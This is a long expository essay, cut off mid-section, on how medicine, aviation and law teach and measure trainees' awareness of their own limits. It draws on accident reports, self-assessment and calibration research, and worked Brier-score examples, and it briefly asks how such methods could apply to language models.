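# How professions train novices to recognize the limits of their competence

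## How trainees become independent, and how self-knowledge is measured

Knowing the limits of one's competence means recognizing when a task is beyond one's knowledge or skill, and then stopping, asking for help or turning the task down. Doctors, pilots and lawyers all need this ability before they can safely work without supervision, and each profession teaches and checks it in its own way. Researchers have studied it most in medicine, less in aviation and very little in law.

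On 8 September 2020 a student pilot with 49 hours of flying experience took off alone from Blackpool, in north-west England, on a navigation exercise. *Reims Cessna F152, G-BHFI* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the flight. He and his instructor had checked the forecasts, agreed that the weather was good enough, and planned escape routes over low ground in case it worsened. On the first leg he flew north around poor weather, then met more near Clitheroe and turned north again. Approaching Settle he changed course once more to avoid cloud, then decided to practise a diversion for his upcoming skills test. The weather blocked that route too, but he could see blue sky towards Lancaster, so he headed for it.

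Shortly afterwards he flew into cloud. He had practised flying on instruments alone only twice, with an instructor, wearing glasses that hid the view outside. He began the 180-degree turn he had learned for this situation, became disoriented and lost more than 400 feet in a minute. While he was circling to gather his thoughts, the right wheel hit a hill. He regained control, climbed, and returned to Blackpool unhurt with help from a radar controller. The training organisation attributed the accident partly to inexperience and to a planned altitude 500 feet below the safe minimum. It also blamed confirmation bias, because each patch of bad weather had given way to better and so each detour seemed to confirm that going on was safe. He had noticed the cloud each time but had not considered these signs together.

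Another student faced much the same choice over Wales in November 2009. On the last leg of a solo cross-country flight, the cloud came down and she lost sight of her next checkpoint and a mast she knew well. She made an urgency call and told controllers that she would land at a disused aerodrome. According to the AAIB's *Piper PA-28-161 Cherokee Warrior III, G-CEMD, 9 November 2009* (2014), the aircraft bounced, veered off the runway into soft ground and tipped onto its nose. Her decision looks much better than his, yet both flights ended with a damaged aircraft and an unhurt pilot, so a single outcome is weak evidence of a pilot's judgement.

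### Three routes to unsupervised work

Doctors gain independence in small steps. Medical students learn under the responsibility of others. In the United States, graduates then become residents, doctors who treat patients under supervision while they train. Most state medical boards issue a permit for this supervised work, and some grant a full licence only after two or three years of it, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Licensure*. At West Virginia University, first-year residents start under direct supervision. At the next level, the supervisor need only be immediately available, and at the loosest level, the supervisor reviews the care afterwards. A step can be as small as one procedure. Surgical residents at Northwestern University may insert a central line, a catheter into a large vein, under indirect supervision only after they have passed a simulation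 test and done the procedure satisfactorily on patients at least three times under direct supervision. Educators call a supervisor's decision to loosen control entrustment. In *Balancing Supervision and Independence in Residency Training*, Buchanan and Michelfelder (2015) recommend giving first-year residents more independence if they master the skills and also show that they can recognize the limits of their authority. They also recommend that supervisors take back some of that independence for a time after a mistake.

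Pilots first work unsupervised much earlier, before they are fully qualified. *§ 61.87 Solo requirements for student pilots*, in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, bars students from flying alone until they have met its requirements and an instructor has endorsed them. Under the eCFR, a student who wants to fly solo from the home airport to another one needs a further endorsement, and for longer cross-country flights must also train in the necessary manoeuvres and procedures. Instructors judge the particular trip as well as the student. The New Zealand CAA's *Visual navigation*, guidance from that country's aviation regulator, advises them to send students only on routes that match their competence, with ample weather margins and carefully checked plans. The final requirement is to pass the check ride, a practical flight test with an examiner, after which the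 pilot decides alone whether to fly.

Lawyers' routes to independent practice differ by country. In England and Wales, would-be solicitors who take the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE) need two years of qualifying work experience, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s *Employers and qualifying work experience*. The SRA does not assess that experience, according to the Law Society's *Requirements and cost*, and relies on the examinations to decide who is competent. Barristers, the specialist advocates, serve a pupillage of 12 months or more, according to the Bar Standards Board's *Bar Qualification Manual*. The first six months are normally non-practising, after which the pupil can apply for a provisional practising certificate. Canada has articling, a period of work under a supervising lawyer. In Ontario it lasts eight to ten months, according to Legal Line's *The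 Articling Program*. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Prospective Candidates* describes an eight-month alternative, with training in a simulated firm followed by a work placement. Most US states have no compulsory apprenticeship. A graduate who passes the bar examination and a character review can take clients immediately, subject to a professional duty of competence.

Medical trainees often get permission to work independently one procedure at a time, and student pilots get it one flight at a time. New lawyers mostly get it all at once, perhaps without any examiner ever having watched them exercise judgement about a particular case. Supervisors in medicine and aviation therefore have many more chances to find out whether a trainee knows when to stop.

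### Noticing doubt and acting on it

"Knowing one's limits" can mean two different judgements. Self-assessment is a general rating of one's ability in a field, made outside any particular task, such as "I am good at reading X-rays". Self-monitoring is noticing, during a particular task, whether one is likely to get it right. Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson (2020), in *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty*, give examples of questions doctors might ask themselves: "Do I need to check this?" for self-monitoring, and whether to brush up on current best practice for self-assessment.

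A resident who overrates their skill in general may still sense that a particular patient does not fit the usual picture, and that sense protects the patient. Research does not always distinguish this awareness from general self-assessment. Johnson, Durning and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review of self-monitoring in graduate medical education*, found a sparse literature with inconsistent terms and unclear definitions. They also found that in 84% of cases trainees judged themselves after finishing the task, which is late if the purpose is to decide whether to hand it over.

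Neither judgement helps a patient unless the trainee acts on it. Buchanan and Michelfelder discuss a fictional first-year resident, Chad, who is working a night shift and treating a four-year-old girl with a fever and ear pain. The girl gets worse, and he begins to worry about meningitis, which he could rule out only with a spinal tap. He picks up the phone to call the senior doctor, then hesitates, because he does not want to wake her for something trivial or seem unable to decide for himself. When he does call, she says it is most likely an ear infection and tells him to wait. An hour later, still worried, he does the spinal tap with only a nurse to help. The child does not have meningitis.

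Chad's self-monitoring worked, in that he knew all night that he was unsure, and more so after the call. His mistake was to put off acting on his doubt and then do an invasive procedure alone instead of calling again or asking another doctor. Buchanan and Michelfelder hold that he would have deserved the same criticism if the test had found meningitis. They add that the senior doctor could have invited him to call back or offered to come in. Chad is fictional, but Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'*, describe real medical trainees as similarly reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary. A test of confidence alone would miss this problem, since a trainee can report every doubt accurately on paper and still not call for help.

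Acting late can be nearly as bad as not acting. One pilot in Australia flew into cloud on a first solo navigation exercise in 2016, and afterwards told investigators that the stress had made it much harder to process information. The pilot's advice to others with little experience, in the ATSB's *VFR into IMC involving Cessna 172, VH-EOV, near Gold Coast Airport*, was to turn back early if the weather is not as expected. (The ATSB is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, and the title refers to a flight under visual rules that enters conditions requiring instruments.)

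### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Researchers can measure self-monitoring by asking people how likely each of their answers is to be right, then checking the answers. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Resolution is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Overconfidence is average confidence that exceeds the share of answers that are right.

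The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, depends on both calibration and resolution. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes confident errors more heavily, so a wrong answer at 60% confidence adds 0.36 to the sum, and one at 90% adds 0.81. People also get the best expected score by reporting their confidence honestly. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

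Suppose two residents, Adams and Baker, each make 100 diagnoses and get 70 right. Adams states 70% confidence in every diagnosis. The 70 right answers each add 0.3², or 0.09, and the 30 wrong ones each add 0.7², or 0.49. The total is 21, and dividing by 100 diagnoses gives a Brier score of 0.21.

Baker states 90% confidence on 60 cases and gets 54 of them right, then states 40% confidence on the other 40 and gets 16 right. The squared errors for the first group sum to 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.4, and those for the second sum to 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16 = 9.6. The total is 15, and dividing by the 100 cases gives a Brier score of 0.15.

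Both residents are perfectly calibrated, and neither is overconfident, since Baker's average confidence is also 70%. The whole difference of 0.06 comes from resolution, and it is large in practice. If a senior doctor has time to look at 40 of the 100 cases, Baker can refer the 40 doubtful ones and keep 60, of which 6 are wrong. Adams has no basis for choosing which cases to refer, and referring 40 at random would leave about 18 wrong diagnoses among the remaining 60.

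Calibration still matters. A third resident, Clark, has the same results as Baker but says 100% where Baker says 90%, and 60% where Baker says 40%. Clark's average confidence is 84%, which is 14 percentage points too high. Clark's Brier score is 0.172, worse than Baker's but better than that of Adams, who is perfectly calibrated. A supervisor who knows Clark's habits could pick out the same 40 cases to check. But if the hospital tells residents to call whenever they are less than 50% sure, Baker will call about all 40 and Clark will never call.

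Doctors do not usually think in percentages, so Tweed and colleagues defined certainty by what the student would have to do next. They studied 737 medical students at the University of Otago in New Zealand, who each took four tests of 150 multiple-choice questions over two years. After each answer, the student chose one of four levels of certainty. The lowest, "no certainty", meant that the answer was effectively a guess and the student would need to consult someone or something before considering any response. The highest, "high certainty", meant that the student would not need to consult anyone. Second-year students got 27% of their "no certainty" answers and 79% of their "high certainty" answers right. Fifth-year students got 40% and 88% right.

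That is resolution, but the scale cannot strictly measure calibration because "moderate certainty" does not correspond to any percentage. About 16% of all high-certainty answers were wrong, even though the students said they would not need to check them. The supposed guesses were right more often than chance, which would be at most 20% because every question had at least five options.

Tweed and colleagues counted a student's self-monitoring as adequate on a test if correctness rose with certainty and if the student's high-certainty answers were not significantly less accurate than those of the students as a whole. 87% of the test results met that standard. The comparison with other students is lenient, since they could all pass even if they were all overconfident. The students also had two weeks to finish each test in their own time, with no consequences for their marks as long as they took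 part seriously. The results don't show how the same people would behave at three in the morning with a sick child and a sleeping supervisor.

This kind of measurement requires many similar tasks with answers that can be checked. Medical students can complete 150 such tasks in one test. Student pilots only occasionally face a serious decision about whether to turn back, and lawyers may not learn for years, if ever, whether their advice was sound. This is probably one reason the evidence is so lopsided.

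The same measures apply to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Developers shape such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they give a model's outputs a score, called the reward, and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like a resident, a model can confidently answer a question that is beyond it or continue a task it should hand back. The professions have long worked on this problem in people, and the question for AI is which of their mechanisms can train a model to report when it cannot do a task.

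## Rating one's own overall ability

The easiest way to find out whether people know their limits is to ask them how good they are. Doctors' continuing education already depends on this kind of self-assessment. Most US state medical boards require doctors to keep studying, but the doctors choose the courses, so they need to know where they are weak. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006), a review in the medical journal JAMA, examined whether they do.

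### Seventeen studies of doctors

Davis and colleagues had 725 articles after removing duplicates and irrelevant titles. They discarded 695 based on their abstracts, read the other 30 in full and kept 17. Each included study had to compare self-ratings with a repeatable outside measure, and at least half of its participants had to be practising doctors, residents or similar professionals. They excluded studies of medical students and studies from outside the UK, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

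In their review, Davis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of self-assessment. Six studies dealt with predictive self-assessment, in which doctors forecast how they will do on a coming test. Nine dealt with summative self-assessment, in which doctors rate either a performance they have just finished or their competence in general. The remaining two dealt with concurrent self-assessment, in which doctors identify what they currently need to learn.

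Three of the studies used two outside measures each, which made 20 comparisons in all. In 13 comparisons, self-ratings were weakly related, unrelated or inversely related to the outside measure. The other seven showed a positive association.

One of the inverse results came from 93 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who rated their confidence in giving knee injections and then injected a model knee while observers scored them. More confident people tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.25 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation). In a larger study, 311 US residents in family medicine predicted their scores on a knowledge examination. The correlations between predicted and actual scores were below 0.3 in every category, so the predictions accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Residents who scored in the lowest quarter made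 the least accurate predictions.

Davis and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. Nine of the studies did not usefully describe the people who had declined to take part. Many used untested questionnaires, several had statistical flaws, and only one mentioned keeping the outside assessor unaware of the self-ratings. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers did not try to combine the numbers. They accepted that a reader might find 17 studies too few, but thought the results fairly consistent.

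The count of 13 against 7 is rough for other reasons too. It gives a study of 12 residents the same weight as one of 414 specialists. One of the seven positive comparisons looks misclassified, because the doctors in it who thought themselves most sensitive to patients' emotions were significantly less accurate at diagnosing distress. The count probably also misses some real relationships. One study had only 24 participants, so a correlation had to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of students in law, medicine, engineering and other subjects, in which self-ratings and outside ratings correlated at 0.39 on average. A small study could easily miss a relationship of that size. Doctors' self-ratings probably contain some information, but far too little to decide what a particular doctor should be allowed to do.

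### Surgical residents, law students and pilots

How accurate self-ratings look also depends on whose ratings they are compared with. *Resident Self-Other Assessor Agreement* (Lipsett, Harris and Downing, 2011) reports a year of ratings for 62 surgical residents at Johns Hopkins University. The residents, their peers, nurses and the attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge) all used the same five-point scale. Residents' ratings of their specific competencies mostly correlated with those of the attending physicians at 0.35 to 0.45, close to the average for students.

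The residents whom others rated lowest tended to overrate themselves, but the size of the gap depended on who rated them. Summed over all the specific competencies, the lowest quarter's self-ratings were 5.14 points above the nurses' ratings but only 0.39 points above the attending physicians'. Most of the gap with the nurses was in behaviour, such as teamwork and communication, rather than in medical knowledge or patient care. Perhaps nurses see conduct that attending physicians miss. But nurses also used more of the scale than the other raters did, and that alone would push their lowest ratings further below the residents' self-ratings.

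When the residents had to give a single rating of their overall performance, even the best quarter rated themselves about a third of a point higher than the attending physicians did, although they had underrated themselves on the specific competencies. People seem to rate themselves more favorably when the question is broad. Breidert and Fite (2009), in *Self Assessment*, a review for the US Army of health, education, business and military research, likewise concluded that people rate themselves more accurately when the criteria are specific and measurable.

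Law students have produced some of the least accurate self-ratings. *Optimistic Overconfidence* surveyed students entering the University of Illinois College of Law between 2014 and 2019, asking where their first-year grades would place them among their classmates. The 629 who answered expected on average to beat about 75% of the class, and 95% expected to finish at or above the middle. Their predictions were essentially unrelated to their grades (a correlation of 0.06). Their law school admission test scores, which they already knew, would have been a better basis for prediction, with a correlation of 0.41. The few students who expected to finish in the bottom half did no worse than the rest.

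These students had barely begun law school. They had never taken a law exam and had hardly met the people they were comparing themselves with, and some may have stated what they hoped for rather than what they expected. The result is therefore weak evidence about trainee lawyers who have already handled cases, but it does show that a newcomer's confidence is a poor guide to how well they will do.

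The results for pilots are more encouraging, at least after some time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sponsored a project that trained a group of its own employees to fly and then followed them for two years. *Effects of Different Distributions of Training Time* (Shelnutt, Spears and Prophet, 1981) describes the first phase. Just before a test flight at the end of training, the students predicted how many errors they would make on each manoeuvre, and afterwards they estimated how many they had made. For the 37 students with complete data, the correlation with actual errors was 0.00 for the predictions and 0.04 for the estimates made after landing. As a group, the students had a fair idea of which manoeuvres were hard, but their predictions did not show which of them would fly well. Shelnutt and colleagues called the self-ratings "essentially worthless"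 for deciding who needs more training.

When the exercise was repeated eight months later, the pilots' ratings matched their performance much more closely. Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) report in *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* that ratings across all the manoeuvres now correlated with errors at 0.50 when pilots gave them before the flight and 0.69 when they gave them after it. The average correlation for single manoeuvres was only 0.36, and Childs and colleagues concluded that pilots could not identify the particular skills they needed to practise. That conclusion seems a little harsh, since the correlation for surgical residents was about the same.

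The improvement probably came more from growing differences between the pilots than from growing self-knowledge. At the end of training, they had all followed similar courses and made few errors, so they differed little. Over the next eight months, some took about 40 hours of further instruction in instrument flying, while others hardly flew. Hours of that instruction correlated with errors at −0.74, so any pilot could have made a decent guess at their own performance from their logbook. A similar lack of variation may partly explain the law students' inaccuracy, since the college had selected them for similar grades and test scores.

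The project also showed why pilots need to judge themselves well. Two years after qualifying, when most had not flown for months, they got 42% of the scored items wrong, 33 percentage points more than at the end of training. The only compulsory check was a review with an instructor every 24 months, with no fixed list of skills to cover. Between reviews, the pilots had to notice for themselves that their skills had faded. The researchers collected no self-ratings at 16 or 24 months, so it is not known whether the pilots noticed.

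### Are the unskilled also unaware?

In several of these studies, the weakest performers overrated themselves most. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, proposed an explanation now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. They argued that doing a task well and judging whether one has done it well often require the same skill. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and, for the same reason, will not see what is wrong with them.

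Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, grammar and logical reasoning. In the humour study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of professional comedians. The students then estimated how well they could recognize what is funny compared with other Cornell students. Across all the studies, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, ahead of about 12% of the others, but placed themselves at the 62nd.

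If the explanation is right, making people more competent should make them think less of their earlier work. Kruger and Dunning tested this in their fourth study by training students in logical reasoning. After the training, the weak students judged their ability and their test results more accurately. This suggests that trainees see their errors only once they have begun to learn how to avoid them, so it may be hard to teach them their limits before teaching them the job.

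Critics reply that the famous graph, with its huge overestimates at the bottom and small underestimates at the top, would appear even if weak and strong students had equally poor insight. Their argument combines two effects. Guesses and scores are imperfectly correlated, so people with extreme scores tend to make less extreme guesses. This is regression to the mean, and it puts the lowest scorers' guesses closer to the middle, on average, than their scores. Most people also think they are better than average, which raises guesses overall.

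A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose everybody, skilled or not, estimates their standing like this:

Estimated percentile = 65 + 0.08 × (actual percentile − 50)

If people guessed their percentile as 65 + 0.08 × (true percentile − 50), the average guess would be 15 points too high, and guesses would barely change with actual ability. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would guess 62 on average, and the top quarter, whose average is 87.5, would guess 68. Fortune (2023) gives the same two guesses for Kruger and Dunning's logic test. This match doesn't prove that people think this way, because a straight line can pass through any two points. But the formula doesn't assume that unskilled people are especially bad at judging themselves, and it still makes the bottom quarter wrong by 49.5 points and the top quarter by only 19.5.

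Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They answered that regression alone would produce errors of equal size at the top and the bottom, whereas theirs were larger at the bottom. They were right about regression alone, since the formula without the optimism gives an error of 34.5 points at each end. But adding 15 points to everyone's guess increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top, which produces the lopsided pattern.

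The effect also shrinks when people estimate their scores instead of their rank. According to Scientific American, the weakest quarter on the logic test got about 10 of the 20 questions right and the strongest about 17. Both groups guessed about 14, so the weakest overestimated their scores by about 4 questions and the strongest underestimated theirs by about 3. The similarity in guesses is even clearer among the Illinois law students. Those who finished in the top quarter had predicted a place at about the 79th percentile, but nearly everybody had predicted something similar, so their accuracy is little evidence of good judgement.

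Later researchers have looked for evidence that the formula could not produce. In *Unskilled and unaware*, Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 653 university students in the United Arab Emirates to estimate their score on a quiz they had just taken and say how confident they were in the estimate. The bottom quarter scored 47 out of 100 on average and guessed 71, while the top quarter scored 89 and guessed 86. Strong students were less confident when their estimates were less accurate, as one would expect of people with some insight, but weak students were more confident when theirs were less accurate.

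Coutinho and colleagues take this as support for Kruger and Dunning, but there is a simpler explanation. In every quarter of the class, students who gave themselves higher scores were more confident in those estimates. High estimates are usually inaccurate for weak students and accurate for strong ones. A general link between high estimates and high confidence would therefore produce opposite patterns in the two groups, whether or not either had any insight into their own performance.

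*Unskilled and unaware* (2024) followed about 1,600 students in three university physics courses. They predicted their marks just before and just after each exam, with a chance of a cash prize for coming within three percentage points. Weaker students were more overconfident in all three courses and worse at correcting their predictions after seeing the questions, which suggests that they did not know they were struggling. However, one test of this was whether students had cut their error by at least half, which is harder for those who start with a large error. For example, lowering a prediction by five points halves an overestimate of ten points but not one of twenty.

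Neither study settles the matter. The training experiment is still the best evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, because changing people's skill also changed their self-ratings, which regression does not readily explain. The graph that made the effect famous is much weaker evidence. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If weak trainees misjudge themselves because they lack the skill, they need to learn more of it before anyone can rely on their self-ratings. If nearly everyone has poor insight and a flattering view of themselves, strong trainees need outside measures of their performance as well. On either explanation, a supervisor who relies on self-ratings will overrate the trainees who most need supervision.

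### Asking people how self-aware they are

A supervisor might try to get round this by asking trainees how well they know their limits instead of how good they are. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, tested whether people can answer such a question. ("Metacognitive monitoring" is psychologists' term for self-monitoring.) Double wrote a short questionnaire with statements such as "I always assess my performance" and "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments", and it met the usual statistical standards for questionnaires.

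Members of the public first did two kinds of task online. In one, they saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and chose the box with more. In the other, they solved puzzles with abstract shapes. All of them rated their confidence after each choice about the dots, and 87 also did so after each puzzle. Double used these ratings to work out each person's resolution. About four weeks later, 179 of the participants filled in the questionnaire.

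People who claimed to monitor themselves well had slightly worse resolution, with correlations of −0.15 for the dots and −0.23 for the puzzles. They also did worse on both tasks and were more confident about the dots. The negative correlations came mainly from the statements about how often people check themselves. The statements about being accurate, which are closest to a claim to know one's limits, had no reliable relation to resolution. The questionnaire also didn't predict two more refined measures that adjust for how well people did on the dots.

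The tasks used dots and puzzles, which are very different from work on a hospital ward, and participants may have been thinking of their jobs when they answered the questionnaire. Double also mentions an analysis of 23 earlier studies that found a small positive correlation of 0.22 between questionnaires and measures taken during a task. It would therefore be rash to conclude that people who say they know their limits are worse at knowing them. But none of these results would justify letting a resident work alone because of a high score on such a questionnaire. People judge themselves better when they rate a particular answer while working on it, and the right feedback can improve their ratings, but in both cases somebody has to compare the ratings with actual performance.

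## Noticing trouble during the work

A resident about to insert a central line needs to know whether they can manage this one, in this patient, not whether they are better than average at central lines. In 2007 Eva and Regehr, who study medical education in Canada, argued that research on self-assessment had largely missed this difference. They doubted that overall ratings, like those in the JAMA review, were the right thing to measure.

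People also have misleading reasons to trust their overall ratings of themselves. In the lecture slides *The real problem of self-assessment*, Regehr (2021) points out that anyone can name an extreme weakness, such as being unable to play professional football, and mistake this for insight. Evidence about strengths tends to be flattering. After a talk, for example, the speaker hears from the people who come up, and they say nice things. Regehr concludes that people are least likely to be self-aware in the areas where they most need to be. That conclusion comes from studies of overall ratings and may not hold for people's sense of a particular task.

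### Answer now or defer

To measure that sense, Eva and Regehr gave people general-knowledge questions on a computer. Participants typed an answer if they felt confident and otherwise deferred the question. They later gave their best guess on the deferred questions, which showed whether they had been right to hold back. As in the older studies, participants also estimated how many questions they would get right.

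Their estimates of the total were poor, but their behaviour on single questions reflected what they knew. They tended to defer questions they would have got wrong, and they took longer over the wrong answers they did give. Given a choice of subjects, they started with those they knew better. In two further studies, reported in *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring*, Eva and Regehr (2011) also found that performance correlated poorly with overall self-ratings but was strongly related to the choice to answer or defer, the time taken over that choice, and people's confidence in their answers.

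Medical students behave similarly when the questions are multiple choice. In one such test, 67 students first answered only the questions they felt confident about, then went back to the rest. They got 71% of the first set right and 40% of the deferred ones, some no doubt by luck. The deferred questions were clearly harder for them. But if they had looked up only the deferred answers, they would still have gotten 29% of the first set wrong.

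People can spot their doubtful answers and yet misjudge their total score, partly because the two tests make different comparisons. Self-monitoring studies compare a person's answers with one another, and questions vary so much in difficulty that the hard ones are fairly easy to spot. Studies of overall ratings compare people with one another, and people on the same course may differ much less. Someone can also correctly rank their answers from most to least doubtful while being too confident about all of them. Clark, the imaginary resident who would never have called for help, would have done well in most of these experiments.

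It is also unclear how specific a question about competence must be for people to answer it accurately. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* recommends asking doctors to rate themselves as doctors in general, on a topic such as high blood pressure, and on a single question about that topic, then comparing the accuracy of the three ratings. Participants in the 2007 experiment chose subjects sensibly, which suggests that people know at least something about which topics are their better ones. That would be useful to a supervisor, who can plan for a weak topic in advance but not for a doubt that appears only halfway through a procedure.

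### Candidates in a licensing examination

An examination that people badly want to pass is a better test than trivia questions, which have no consequences. Canadian medical students usually take the first part of the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying examination at the end of medical school, before they start supervised practice. At one sitting, 3,597 candidates each answered 196 multiple-choice questions on a computer, which recorded how long they spent on each question, whether they flagged it to return to later, and whether they changed their answer.

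All three measures differed according to whether the candidate's first answer was right.

| Averaged over strong, borderline and weak candidates | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the question | 56.5 seconds | 68.3 seconds |
| Questions flagged | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Answers changed | 8.4% | 24.0% |

The candidates slowed down and checked for their own purposes, without being asked to rate their confidence. Still, they left the great majority of their wrong answers unflagged and about three-quarters of all their wrong answers unchanged. A supervisor who saw only the flagged questions would have missed most of the errors.

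The signal was also weaker in lower-scoring candidates. The extra time spent on wrong answers averaged 2.17 times its standard deviation among candidates well above the pass mark and 1.20 times among those well below it. Flagging and answer-changing followed the same pattern. Harder questions do not explain the difference, because much of the examination adapted to the candidate and gave easier questions to people who were doing badly. The difference was also the same in the adaptive and non-adaptive parts.

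Lucky guesses could explain some of it. Say two candidates sit a 200-question paper with five options per question, and both know exactly when they are guessing and flag every guess. One blind guess in five is right. The strong candidate knows 150 answers and guesses 50, of which 10 are right. The weak candidate knows 100 and guesses 100, of which 20 are right. Both flag all their wrong answers, but the strong candidate also flags 10 of 160 right answers, or 6%, and the weak one flags 20 of 120, or 17%. The weak candidate's flags therefore separate right answers from wrong ones less well, although both candidates are equally aware of when they are guessing.

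Weak candidates marked 4.2% of questions for another look, while strong candidates marked 12.4%, which is the opposite of what we would expect on this account. So weak candidates seem to have missed more of their doubtful answers, or at least done less about them. This is a milder version of Regehr's point, since even the weakest group slowed down when they were wrong.

It is unclear whether an examiner could use such behaviour to identify individuals who don't notice their mistakes. Candidates were fairly consistent across the six subjects in how well they flagged and changed answers, with reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.79 (the examination marks reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Response times were much less consistent, at 0.38. But the three measures hardly correlated with one another (0.21 at most). A candidate who flagged the right questions was not much more likely to change the right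 answers, which suggests that self-monitoring is not a single underlying talent. The strong candidates may simply have known more medicine, which would have helped them judge answers that looked wrong.

Results also vary from one test to the next. Tweed and colleagues classed 71% of their 737 New Zealand students as monitoring themselves consistently over two years, 14% as inconsistent, and 2.4% as not monitoring themselves. The rest improved or declined. A student who does badly on one such test is therefore more likely to have lapsed on that test than to lack the ability to monitor themselves.

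### Surgeons who slow down

These results may not apply to a hospital. An examination presents its questions one at a time, so the candidate always knows that there is something to decide, whereas a doctor on a ward may have to notice that a routine case has stopped being routine. Flagging a question takes only a click, but a doctor may be embarrassed to call a senior colleague. Some researchers regard flagging and changing answers as exam technique, which a good student could have without being a careful doctor.

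A finding a little closer to practice is that doctors diagnosing skin conditions, like the examination candidates, take longer over the diagnoses they get wrong. Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) looked most closely at real work. In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, they studied how experienced surgeons, who do much of their work automatically, switch to working with more effort when they need to. They interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties for about an hour each. They also spent 147 hours watching five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons perform 29 operations.

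The surgeons behaved differently when they met difficulties or surprises, some deliberately and some without being aware of it, according to a news report by HealthLeaders. Moulton and colleagues sorted what they saw into four kinds of behaviour, some much subtler than others, and call the whole phenomenon "slowing down when you should". The danger is that a surgeon carries on automatically when the situation calls for thought.

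Trainees will usually notice when a surgeon stops operating, but they can easily miss the change when the surgeon only concentrates harder. In the passage HealthLeaders quotes, Moulton warned that trainees who miss these subtler moments are less likely to appreciate what required the effort. They may then come away thinking that the operation was easy. Regehr notes that a student may be unable to see what the teacher sees, and that the teacher may not understand what that is like.

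One remedy is for experts to say what they are noticing, so that trainees do not have to guess. The Moulton Lab showed edited videos of keyhole gallbladder removals to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 of them. The surgeons thought aloud as if they were watching in the operating room, and the researchers searched the transcripts for slowing-down moments that might be useful for teaching and assessing judgement. However, surgeons who are only watching a video may notice things they would miss while operating.

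These studies are good evidence that self-monitoring happens outside examinations, but weaker evidence that it works. The researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, so there was no comparison group with poor judgement. Moulton and colleagues' *‘Slowing Down When You Should’* (2010), which also draws on interviews with 28 surgeons, presents the importance of slowing down for expert judgement as a hypothesis. In interviews, surgeons can also describe only the moments they noticed. To find the ones they missed, someone else would have to decide when they should have slowed down.

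### Pilots who press on

A pilot can notice bad weather and still fly on. The student from Blackpool who hit a hill saw each patch of cloud and turned away from it, but did not consider the patches together. The fourth patch meant more because of the three before it. An examination cannot easily reproduce this mistake, because a candidate can answer or defer each question on its own.

His case also shows why it helps to separate misreading the weather from overrating one's skill. One pilot may think the sky ahead is clearer than it is, while another may see that cloud is closing in but believe they can cope with it. Asking pilots how well they fly on instruments might expose the overconfident one, but not the one who expects to stay clear of cloud. The pilot who misreads the weather needs practice judging visibility and where the weather is heading, while the overconfident pilot needs evidence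 about their own flying, such as a supervised session on instruments that goes badly.

Accident reports are a poor way to find out whether pilots who continue into bad weather more often misread the weather or overrate their skill. Pilots explain their decisions after they know how the flight ended, and those who turned back in good time usually leave no report at all. A simulator avoids both problems because an experimenter can give every pilot the same worsening weather and ask during the flight how far they can see and how likely they are to cope if it gets worse. If the pilots who continue give higher estimates of visibility than those who turn back, they are probably misreading the weather. If their visibility estimates are the same but they rate their chances of coping higher, they are probably overrating their skill.

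Pilots may follow a rule fixed before take-off, such as turning back when visibility drops below a certain distance. The rule works regardless of how they rate their own skill, but they still have to estimate the visibility correctly.

The account of the pilot who flew into cloud in Australia suggests that stress may also weaken self-monitoring as trouble grows. The Canadian candidates were presumably under stress too, and they still slowed down on the questions they got wrong. Unlike the pilot, though, they had no other urgent task to manage while deciding whether to flag a question.

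## Whether experience alone makes confidence accurate

Studies that compare beginners with veterans give little support to the idea that practice alone brings people's confidence into line with their results. If it did, the professions would not need to train calibration, because novices would learn it on the job. These studies compare different people at one moment instead of following the same people for years, so they cannot show how any individual changes.

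### Doctors

In 2005 Charles Friedman and colleagues compared 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists (qualified specialists in adult medicine). Each person read nine detailed case summaries from a set of 36 hard cases with known answers, then listed possible diagnoses and stated their confidence in them. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis.

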